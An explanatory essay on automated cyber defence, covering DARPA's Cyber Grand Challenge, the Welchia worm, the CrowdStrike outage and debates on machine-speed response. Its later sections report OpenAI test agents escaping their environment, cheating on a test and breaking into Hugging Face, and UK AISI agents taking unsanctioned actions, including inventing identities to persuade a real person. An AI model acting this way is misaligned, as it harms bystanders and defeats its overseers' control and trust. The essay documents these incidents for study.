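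When a filter sends a message to the spam folder, the sender usually hears nothing. Rejecting the message is harsher, but the sender normally gets an error notice and can telephone instead. The worst outcome for both sender and recipient is what Herr and Levine call a "silent discard", in which the receiving server reports success and then deletes the message. They recommend that a server rejecting mail under DMARC give the reason. This helps an honest sender fix the problem, but it can also help an attacker get past the filter.

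Domain owners can also ask for DMARC reports, which receivers are supposed to send at least once a day. These show which mail is failing the checks, so a company might discover that its invoicing service was never authorized to send mail from its domain. Someone on a blocklist can ask for removal, and some listings expire once the spam stops. But a business that shares a range of IP addresses with spammers may have to wait for its hosting company to act, or switch hosts.

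All these remedies take time, and the message may not be worth much by then. A job offer found in the spam folder after the deadline is of little use to either side. Gmail deletes messages after they have been in the spam folder for 30 days.

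## DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines

A mail provider that blocks a legitimate message loses little, because the sender bears most of the harm. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held a hacking contest whose rules penalised defenders for mistakes of this kind. More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August. Their computer systems attacked one another and repaired their own software for nine hours without human help. DARPA called it the first all-machine hacking tournament and paid the top three teams $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

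### The scoring formula

Every system ran its own copies of the same network services, small custom-made programs with flaws hidden in them. The contest used 82 services, usually 15 at a time, and lasted 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. In each round, a system could submit patched versions of its own services and exploits against its rivals. An exploit is an input that uses a flaw to take control of a program or read its secret data. DARPA's referee computers ran the exploits, tested the services and kept score.

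Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring, point out in *House Rules* (2018) that it is easy to write a perfectly secure program, because a program that does nothing is secure. They therefore had to reward services for working as well as for resisting attack. A system's score for one service in one round was 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. The referee sent each service ordinary requests, checked the answers, and measured how much extra time and memory a patch used. The worse of the two results counted. The first 5% of extra time or memory was free, but a patch that doubled either one scored 0.
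- **Security** was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system's own exploit beat.

A service that passed every test, resisted every attack and beat three of the six rivals earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5, or 300 points. If a patch cut its availability score to 0.8, it earned 240. Installing any patch took the service offline for a round, in which it earned nothing, and rivals could download and study the patch.

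The referee sent ordinary requests to simulate customers, and a defender lost points if it failed to serve them. An attacker lost no points for damaging a rival's service.

### To patch or to wait

Suppose a service has ten rounds left and its owner has no exploit to use on rivals. The service earns 200 points in a round without a break-in, 100 in a round with one, and 0 while it is down for a patch. The table gives the ten-round totals for a perfect patch. In the last row, the owner notices the first break-in at once and patches in the next round.

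| Choice | No attack | Break-in every round until patched |
|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Patch immediately | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch after the first break-in | 2,000 | 1,700 |

Patching immediately always loses 200 points, while waiting for a break-in loses 300 points only if one happens. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of a break-in is above two in three. That threshold depends on DARPA's decision to halve the score after a break-in. If a break-in removed the whole score, the threshold would be one in two.

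A system could not easily tell when a rival had broken in, because a crash might be a sign of a successful exploit or only of a failed attempt.

### What the finalists did

The third-placed system, Mechanical Phish, came from a group of hackers at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the team expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, just above the dividing line in the example. A few hours before the start, the team chose to patch everything. The finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 services.

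The patches also did worse than in rehearsal, when fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it too much. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of the patches, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it. It lost about 17,000 points because services were offline for rounds after each patch.

Afterwards, the team recalculated its score under other strategies. The table also includes a replay from a game-theory paper by Bao and colleagues, discussed below. Each place listed is where that score would have ranked against the other teams' actual results.

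| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Follow the game-theory model | 268,543 | 2nd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

Without the 17,000 points lost to downtime, the real strategy would have earned about 271,000 points, more than never patching. So the patches gained more points than they lost once they were running, but not enough to make up for the downtime from installing them.

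In the last row, a system that never attacked or patched would have won $750,000. That result is the most awkward for DARPA, whose programme manager Mike Walker said in the agency's 2016 announcement that the final gave "clear proof of principle" for machine-speed defence. The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, reached the same result separately, estimating 258,500 points. Both estimates could be somewhat high, because some exploits that failed against patched services might have worked against an idle system. The qualifying round had tested every program against known attacks, but in the final a flaw lost a system no points unless a rival found it.

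Price and colleagues describe other teams' choices without naming the teams. One team generally patched a service only after signs of a break-in, but it kept the patch in place even when the referee reported that the service no longer worked, because its builders had made a last-minute decision to remove the code that checked for this. Another team replaced all but three of its services, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Most teams avoided network filters, which can block an attack before it reaches a service, because they feared the penalty for slowing traffic. Penalizing collateral damage therefore discouraged a useful defence as well as careless ones.

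### How Mayhem kept its lead

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, won the contest. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only ten services. David Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that when a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to keep running the flawed original.

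As a result, Mayhem suffered more break-ins, 160 compared with 68 for Mechanical Phish, counting each service once per round. At 100 points each, the 92 extra break-ins come to about 9,200 points, little more than half of what Mechanical Phish lost to patching downtime.

Mayhem made its last successful attack in round 49. It then developed a fault that slowed the data it received from the referee, and it was idle for most of the second half. But its services kept running, and each still earned 200 points in any round without a break-in. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem earned about 125,000 points over the last 46 rounds. Five of its six rivals earned less, although they were still attacking and patching. The runner-up, Xandra, earned more, but it cut Mayhem's lead only from about 9,500 points to 8,000.

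### Copied exploits and copied patches

A defender that records an exploit can use it against the attacker, or against anyone else with the same flaw. A patch can also reveal a flaw, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was.

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili et al., 2017) includes both risks in a model of two players who run the same flawed software. A player who discovers the flaw can attack, publish a patch or keep the flaw secret for later. Earlier models had concluded that at least one player would always attack, but this one has an equilibrium in which neither does.

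In their example, the first player is much better at finding flaws but has far more to lose. It gains 2 points a round by attacking and loses 20 when the other player attacks. The second player has a 90% chance of copying any exploit used against it, so the first player would probably lose more than it gained by attacking. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because the second player might find it independently. The first player therefore publishes a patch. Turning that patch into an exploit takes 20 rounds, and by then both players have finished patching.

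This peaceful equilibrium depends on both copying and fast patching. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to copy attacks, both players attacked until the end of the game. When they instead doubled the time the second player needed to finish patching, the first player attacked. The model also assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss, so it leaves out bystanders, even though a copied exploit could easily harm them.

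Bao and colleagues tested the model on the contest by estimating the rivals' abilities from the first 15 rounds, then using the model to choose when Mechanical Phish should patch. This produced the second-place score in the table. But in both this replay and Team Shellphish's own, the rivals made the same moves as in 2016. The replays therefore identify good responses to those moves, but these responses may not be equilibrium strategies.

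Copying had little effect on the contest. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Several teams hid back doors in their patches to punish anyone who reused them, but nobody reused those patches. One team added a fake flaw that was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted exploits on it.

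### Damage that spread

Some tactics affected more than their target. Mechanical Phish's patches contained an instruction that froze QEMU, a program that rivals might use to study the patches. According to Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, this froze the organisers' display system during the final, when it was used to show an attack on one of the patched services. The organisers were on neither side, so this is probably the nearest the contest came to harming a bystander.

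Another team's exploits scored points and then left the victim's processor running an endless loop, which could slow the victim's other services on the same machine. Price and colleagues did not measure how many points victims lost as a result.

Mechanical Phish harmed itself in the same way. After it patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The system was set to treat each drop as a sign of a bad patch, so it withdrew all of those patches, which took the services offline again. Its score fell from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40 and did not recover until round 43. A similar error occurred in 2010, when trading firms' programs responded to a fall in the index by abandoning thousands of individual shares. Mechanical Phish lost only points, but defensive updates in ordinary use have caused far larger outages.

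### Outside the arena

Nobody depended on the services in the final, and the competing systems shared no equipment that an attack could disable for all of them. An air gap separated the systems from the outside world. The referee delivered every exploit and allowed at most ten attempts per round against each rival service, which prevented teams from flooding one another with traffic. A losing system had no way to escalate by attacking something else.

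The final also could not show whether such a contest reaches an equilibrium. The teams had fixed their systems' strategies in advance, the average service ran for only about 17 rounds, and DARPA held the event once. In a rematch the teams would presumably have patched less. Exploits would have kept working longer, which could have made patching worthwhile again. The teams might have settled on an intermediate amount of patching, or kept switching between more and less, like the learners in matching pennies.

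The day after the final, Mayhem entered a contest against human teams and finished last of 15. Automated hacking has improved greatly since then. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025, tested how well systems could find and fix flaws. It had no live opponents, so no rival could study a system's patch or attack while the system was installing it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test with attackers but no active defenders. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and switched off the cyber safeguards of the OpenAI models it tested. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although a setup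 error had given that run a head start.

Neither test measures an equilibrium, because only one side could act in each. A security team watching Zero Energy might have stopped some of the attacks by disconnecting parts of the network. In a real company, that would also have cut off the people using those parts.

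## Defensive software that caused outages

Defensive software has also cut people off from networks they rely on, sometimes more widely than the attack it was meant to stop. In two well-documented cases, in 2003 and 2024, defensive software caused an outage that no attacker had triggered.

### A worm that installed patches

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every nine minutes, and it passed 100,000 within a week.

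A second worm, Welchia, appeared on 18 August. Naraine (2003) reports in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that it entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster or through another in Microsoft's web-server software. It then deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004, according to the trade blog Smarter MSP.

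Welchia searched for other machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is present at an address. Slides from the network operators' group NANOG show that each copy targeted its own block of about 65,000 addresses and three neighbouring blocks of the same size. One copy could therefore send some 262,000 pings. A thousand copies in one organisation could send 262 million, nearly all of them to addresses that another copy had already tried. Each computer that Welchia repaired also began sending pings, which added to the traffic.

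A director at the security company Symantec told Naraine that the defensive worm's traffic swamped company networks and kept technicians from cleaning up Blaster. Rowe (2003), the head of technology at Oakland University in Michigan, wrote on a mailing list for campus security staff that the worm "effectively stopped all traffic" there, on top of the effects of a power cut. Smarter MSP reports that it forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand and disrupted the US State Department's visa processing.

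Welchia also came too late to stop the outbreak. Blaster's activity had started to fall within about eight hours and levelled off after a few days, but many computers were still spreading it a year later.

Welchia brought web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy was about to install Microsoft's patch when the worm arrived. It had been testing the patch because earlier ones had caused problems, and it had not hurried because its antivirus software already recognised Blaster. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the network, said that caution usually rewards you but sometimes penalizes you, and that he wished the Navy had acted two days sooner.

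Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that week that the Navy's outage should have ended the case for "defensive worms". Security companies instead settled on software that customers install deliberately and the companies update remotely. Customers agree to this arrangement, but the people who depend on those customers usually don't know about it.

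### The file that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect every program as it starts and block harmful ones. Windows closes ordinary software that fails and keeps running, but a failure in kernel software can crash the whole computer.

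CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the company sent out two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, consisted of data files specifying which behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike wanted these files to keep pace with attackers and regarded them as configuration data rather than code. After an automatic check, each file went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older version of the program.

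In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to this feature, whose definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare with a pattern, while CrowdStrike's code supplied only 20.

CrowdStrike's definition listed 21 items, but its program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because every test and every early data file had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing item. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required a specific value there. The automatic checker used the 21-item definition and passed the file. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st item from the list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed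 Windows. A routine check of the list's length would have prevented this, but the code did not include one.

CrowdStrike ran a stress test in March and had released four files for the feature without trouble by the end of April. It cites those successes as one reason it trusted the July file, but they were weak evidence because none of them had used the broken part.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

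CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). That averages about 109,000 a minute. Computers that came online after the withdrawal were not affected.

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did little for computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that does the same. An affected machine therefore read the bad file and crashed again, often before it could connect to the internet and fetch the corrected one. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug computers into a wired network and restart them, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand or start it from a prepared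 USB drive. Machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. For some cloud servers, technicians had to detach the disk, connect it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back.

Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take more than two million hours. Many machines recovered with less effort, but technicians everywhere were busy at the same time, so companies could hardly help one another. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July.

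The company reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, the latter within normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed. If a tenth of installations had crashed, for instance, 97% online could mean nearly a third of the crashed machines were still down.

The outage hit airlines, banks and health services (Cybersecurity Help, *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed procedures for patients who had not chosen Falcon and had no contract with CrowdStrike. Even the company's customers had agreed to terms that limit its liability. Much of the harm was therefore an external cost. Criminals also exploited the confusion by sending out malware disguised as Falcon updates and recovery instructions.

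### Staged release and its price

The Navy tested for too long and CrowdStrike too little, but each was responding to a real danger. While a security company holds back an update for testing, its customers remain open to attacks that the update would stop. If a customer is hacked during the delay, the company gets the blame, whereas a shorter test usually does no visible harm. Each release that goes well makes the short test look sufficient. Short testing could therefore be a stable equilibrium between security companies and attackers, one that carries a small chance of a very large accident.

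The accident is large because so many organisations share the same defence. If a thousand hospitals each wrote their own security software, they would have far more faults in total, and probably more break-ins, but the faults would appear on different days. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2025) warns that AI could spread the same weakness even more widely if it writes a greater share of code. He suggests that developers could ask AI systems to deliberately vary their designs, which is hard to organise among human programmers.

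With staged release, customers still share one product, but a faulty update doesn't reach all their machines at once. The company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for crashes or a jump in false alarms, and then either withdraws it or moves on to a larger group. However, the machines updated last go without the new protection for longer.

Suppose the company sent an update to 1% of 8.5 million machines immediately, another 9% after one hour and the rest after four hours. The average machine would wait about 3.7 hours for the update. A file like the one of 19 July crashes computers immediately, so the company would catch it in the first group, after about 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million.

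Suppose that one update in 10,000 has such a fault, and that a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a crash. Staging then prevents an average of about 840 crashes per update, which would do as much harm as 8.4 break-ins. The delay does more harm than that only if the update would have stopped more than 2.3 break-ins an hour across all the machines. Most routine updates would probably stop far fewer, but one that blocks a worm like Blaster would stop far more. A company could therefore keep a faster route for emergencies, as long as it doesn't use that route for every update.

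CrowdStrike describes the 19 July file as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so it was apparently not an emergency. Waiting a few hours to release it would probably have done its customers little harm.

CrowdStrike now releases these data files in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Each customer is safest if others install first, but if nearly all of them wait, the early groups may be too small or too different from the rest to reveal a fault.

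The company also fixed the miscount, added the missing check on the list's length, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It hired two outside firms to review its code. Staged release matters more than these technical fixes because they would not catch a completely different mistake.

Microsoft has since added a feature to Windows 11 that can download a repair from the internet when a computer cannot start. It is also working with security companies to move their products out of the kernel. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that it would use whatever Windows offered for this, but that "significant work" remained before a strong security product could run entirely outside the kernel.

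### How much of the response to automate

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that attacks have been automatic for decades. He rejects the claim, made by many security vendors, that AI has made attackers so fast that only AI can respond in time. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable computer in under ten minutes, too fast for any staged update or security team to keep up.

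People still carry out parts of many of the most damaging attacks, including ransomware attacks on companies. Hutchins cites CrowdStrike's figures for how long these intruders take to move from the first computer to another, or to an account with more privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average began falling before ChatGPT came out, so he doubts that AI explains the trend.

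Hutchins also thinks that reading alerts faster would not solve the problem, because companies lose most of the time afterwards, when someone has to confirm the alert, declare an incident and get permission to act. This can take days. If containment takes 30 minutes, the average intruder succeeds even if a program reads the alert in a millisecond. He would rather companies remove what the intruder needs by storing password data where an intruder can't reach it, giving every computer a different administrator password, and stopping office computers from connecting directly to one another.

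He does think software should respond automatically to alerts that are rarely false, such as one for the theft of stored passwords. It should disconnect the computer and lock the account at once, he writes, because a company can always reconnect a computer but can't undo a ransomware attack.

Part of his evidence is already out of date. He points to a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable network in 3 of 10 attempts, at an estimated $8,000 to $42,000 per success. He says a criminal could hire several people for that money. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into the harder Zero Energy network every time and far more cheaply, though neither test had defenders who could quarantine a machine.

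When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, it used the phrase Hutchins objects to, warning that attackers could "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can.

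*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's reasons. An attacker's program can check whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so someone has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon writes that some company directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that the board can't reprimand an attacker.

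He suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. CrowdStrike's update does badly on this test because it reached millions of machines at once, many of them doing critical work, and the company could not undo the crashes remotely. Disconnecting one laptop does much better, which suggests that Hutchins and Chismon could agree on a good deal of automation. Disconnecting a hospital's records server is a harder case, because it could hurt patients even though staff can reconnect the server later.

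Lohn explains why faster software may not make the whole contest faster. Single steps, such as scanning a network or downloading a file, are already so fast that AI can hardly speed them up. AI will help more with slow technical work, such as finding flaws and writing patches. Decisions about a whole operation take longer because people disagree about what they want and often haven't said it. As long as people want to stay in control, even a superhuman system would have to find out whether a company would rather lose a day's sales or risk a leak.

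However, people could give up that control sooner than they need to. Lohn expects that fear of an adversary's AI may speed up delegation more than any real improvement in AI. CrowdStrike followed this pattern on a small scale when it gave up staged testing of its data files for speed, even when no particular attack required it. Lohn calls his judgements preliminary, and he reached them by analysing other scholars' arguments rather than by measuring response times.

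The disagreement is partly about how common AI attackers are. When Martin wrote in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, which supports Hutchins. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says progress in AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But better models do not prove that criminals are using them. Companies could settle more of the disagreement by publishing how long they take to contain an intruder, with and without automatic quarantine, and how often the quarantine cuts off someone harmless.

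### Defences that states might attack early

Automated defence could also make relations between states less stable. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), another CSET study, begins its argument with a weakness of machine learning. Programmers can patch an ordinary flaw, but a model that has learned a false pattern needs retraining, and training it to resist one trick may open it to another. In 2019 researchers found strings of text that made malware look harmless to an antivirus product from the company Cylance. They added the text to 384 malicious files, and the product let 84% of them through. Cylance said it fixed the problem soon afterwards.

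Finding such a weakness is much easier with inside knowledge of the model. A state that might need to get past a rival's defences therefore has a reason to break in years ahead, perhaps while the rival is still building them. The rival has a similar reason to break into the attacker's networks, to learn which tricks its own model must resist. Neither can easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, so each intrusion can prompt another, as the booksellers' price changes did.

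A back door in a widely used model could harm bystanders because it would expose every organisation that relies on the model, and other criminals or states might find it. Attackers could also cause false positives so that a defence harms the people it protects. Hoffman mentions a 2015 accusation that the security company Kaspersky had uploaded fake malware samples so that rival products would flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied the accusation.

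Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case. It assumes that machine-learning defences will work well enough for states to depend on them, and that researchers will not find a general fix for their weaknesses. He acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response so far. Hutchins's evidence about criminals has little bearing on this scenario, because most criminals can move on to an easier target, while a state may need to get into one particular network. States seldom reveal why they broke into a rival's systems, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether machine-learning defences are already giving them a new reason to do so.

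## The Hugging Face intrusion and the PHP flaws of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. Without being told to, they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

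### From Thursday to Monday

The models ran as many separate agents, and Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

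noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. Saturday had 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, and the weekend accounted for about two thirds of the total. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

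The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They also reached some internal data and credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering with those files could have done much wider harm, because other people download them and build on them.

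Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff did not notice suspicious activity on their own network until 19 July, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff had investigated an alert about an earlier run of the same test on 27 June, and those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

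Hugging Face began as a bystander to somebody else's test and became a defender once the agents attacked it. Other people were bystanders throughout. The agents used four accounts on four other online services, one of them to relay traffic and another to store data. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to check their accounts for unusual activity.

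The attack did not improve the models' test results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had found the answers. Costs hold spammers back, but these agents overestimated what they would gain and bore none of the damage. The contest was unlikely to settle on its own. It ended when Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI began stopping its test runs.

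### How Hugging Face found and traced the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security records and pick out the few that might matter. In July, several of these records together revealed the intrusion. The company then gave the record of the attack to its own AI agents, which worked out the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

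This is the company's own estimate, and it did not run the two methods side by side. The estimate is believable, though, because a person reading one record a minute would need about seven working weeks to read 17,000. The time saved also mattered for the repair, since a company can't replace stolen credentials until it knows which ones the intruder took.

But fast analysis did not prevent the weekend's damage. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages an employee within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an alert could previously wait until Monday. At Saturday's pace, the agents could take another 320 actions for each hour an alert waited. Marcus Hutchins's complaint about security vendors fits this case, because the company already had software that could read the signals quickly and needed a person to act on them.

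If the new rule keeps waking people at three in the morning for false positives, they will start to ignore the pager. The rule therefore depends on the AI sorting alerts accurately, as well as on someone being awake.

### The filters that refused the responders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models over the internet, which required sending them large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported the refusals.

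The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it locally also meant that the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

The blocked requests were false positives from filters meant to prevent the misuse of AI for hacking. OpenAI had switched off its own filters of this kind for the test that led to the attack, so filters hindered the victim but not the attacking agents. Hugging Face did not know this when it wrote its disclosure, but it pointed out that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy, whatever model was involved. It added that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and reported its experience to the providers.

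The programmer Simon Willison regards the incident as the best evidence so far that unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Broad access is hard to give to defenders alone, because a filter that accepted anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would soon accept attackers who made the same claim. Suppose that helping one attacker does 100 times as much harm as refusing one responder. Refusing everybody is then the better policy if more than one request in 101 comes from an attacker. But attackers can use open-weight models too. If nine in ten refused attackers switch to one, refusing an attacker prevents only a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold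 rises to one in 11. These figures are invented, but the real threshold would probably also rise as open-weight models improve, so a filter that made sense two years ago may now mostly be stopping defenders.

Providers can also judge the sender instead of the message, as mail filters did when wording became a poor guide. Defenders can apply to join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which added Hugging Face after the intrusion. Checking people in advance should reduce both kinds of error. However, it helps only those who applied before they were attacked, and a small organisation with no security staff is unlikely to have thought of it. The "social burden", a term Milli and colleagues used for credit scores, falls on the honest people who find it hardest to prove their honesty.

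The refusals seem to have done little more than delay Hugging Face, since few companies are better placed to set up a large AI model at short notice. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations were supposed to do without the hardware to run one. Another replied that four small machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2 and that they did not "cost a fortune". A smaller organisation would still have to buy the machines and learn to use them before an attack.

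### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Unlike OpenAI, which had meant to keep its agents off the internet, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and counted how often they did things it had not allowed. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the results, which the institute published in August. In 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity scenario, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it.

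The institute found no real-world harm, but it described some of the activity as sustained, potentially harmful and "directed at real people and organisations". One run can include several such actions, so the share of runs that went wrong may be lower than 16%. A single scenario may also happen to trigger bad behaviour in one model more than in another, so the count does not establish that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result does make the Hugging Face intrusion look less like a freak event, because agents from two companies acted against outsiders in a test designed by a third party, without having to break out of anything first.

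### Two flaws in PHP

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, also helped find one of the year's most serious security problems before it did much damage. PHP is a programming language that runs on the web servers behind about 70% of websites, by one estimate. Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, used the model to audit PHP's source code in August 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal article *AI Just Found a Bug* (McMillan, 2026). OpenAI paid for the audit. The audit found two flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) also gives the model a key role in the discovery.

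The flaws were more than ten years old. The plan was to announce them in late October with a complete fix, but details leaked on social media on 20 October. Alion (2026), an IT company that summarised the BBC's coverage for Taiwan's yam News, reports that this forced PHP's developers to publish early. They released the patches at 13:40 UTC on 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how few people do this work. One of them, the volunteer Ondřej Surý, prepared the packages that many operators would install.

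AI had sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. About two months passed between the audit and the patch, and each extra week increased the risk of a leak. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but at least one attacker seems to have known about them before the public did. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a running collection of statements about the flaws, quotes Amazon's account of an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, which was logged by decoy servers Amazon runs to record attacks. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

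More attempts on Amazon's decoys began at about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, nearly 12 hours before the patches came out. Attackers knew that a flaw existed and that a fix was coming, so they had reason to hurry. People shared temporary workarounds, but Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's developers, warned that only upgrading PHP would work, so until the patches came out, website operators could protect their sites only by switching them off.

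### Websites that went offline

Security agencies in the UK, the EU, the US and elsewhere advised organisations to consider taking their websites offline if they could not patch at once. McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, reports that the British government ordered dozens of official websites offline and that a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords this was to protect data. Some Finnish government pages were down, and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre took its own site offline.

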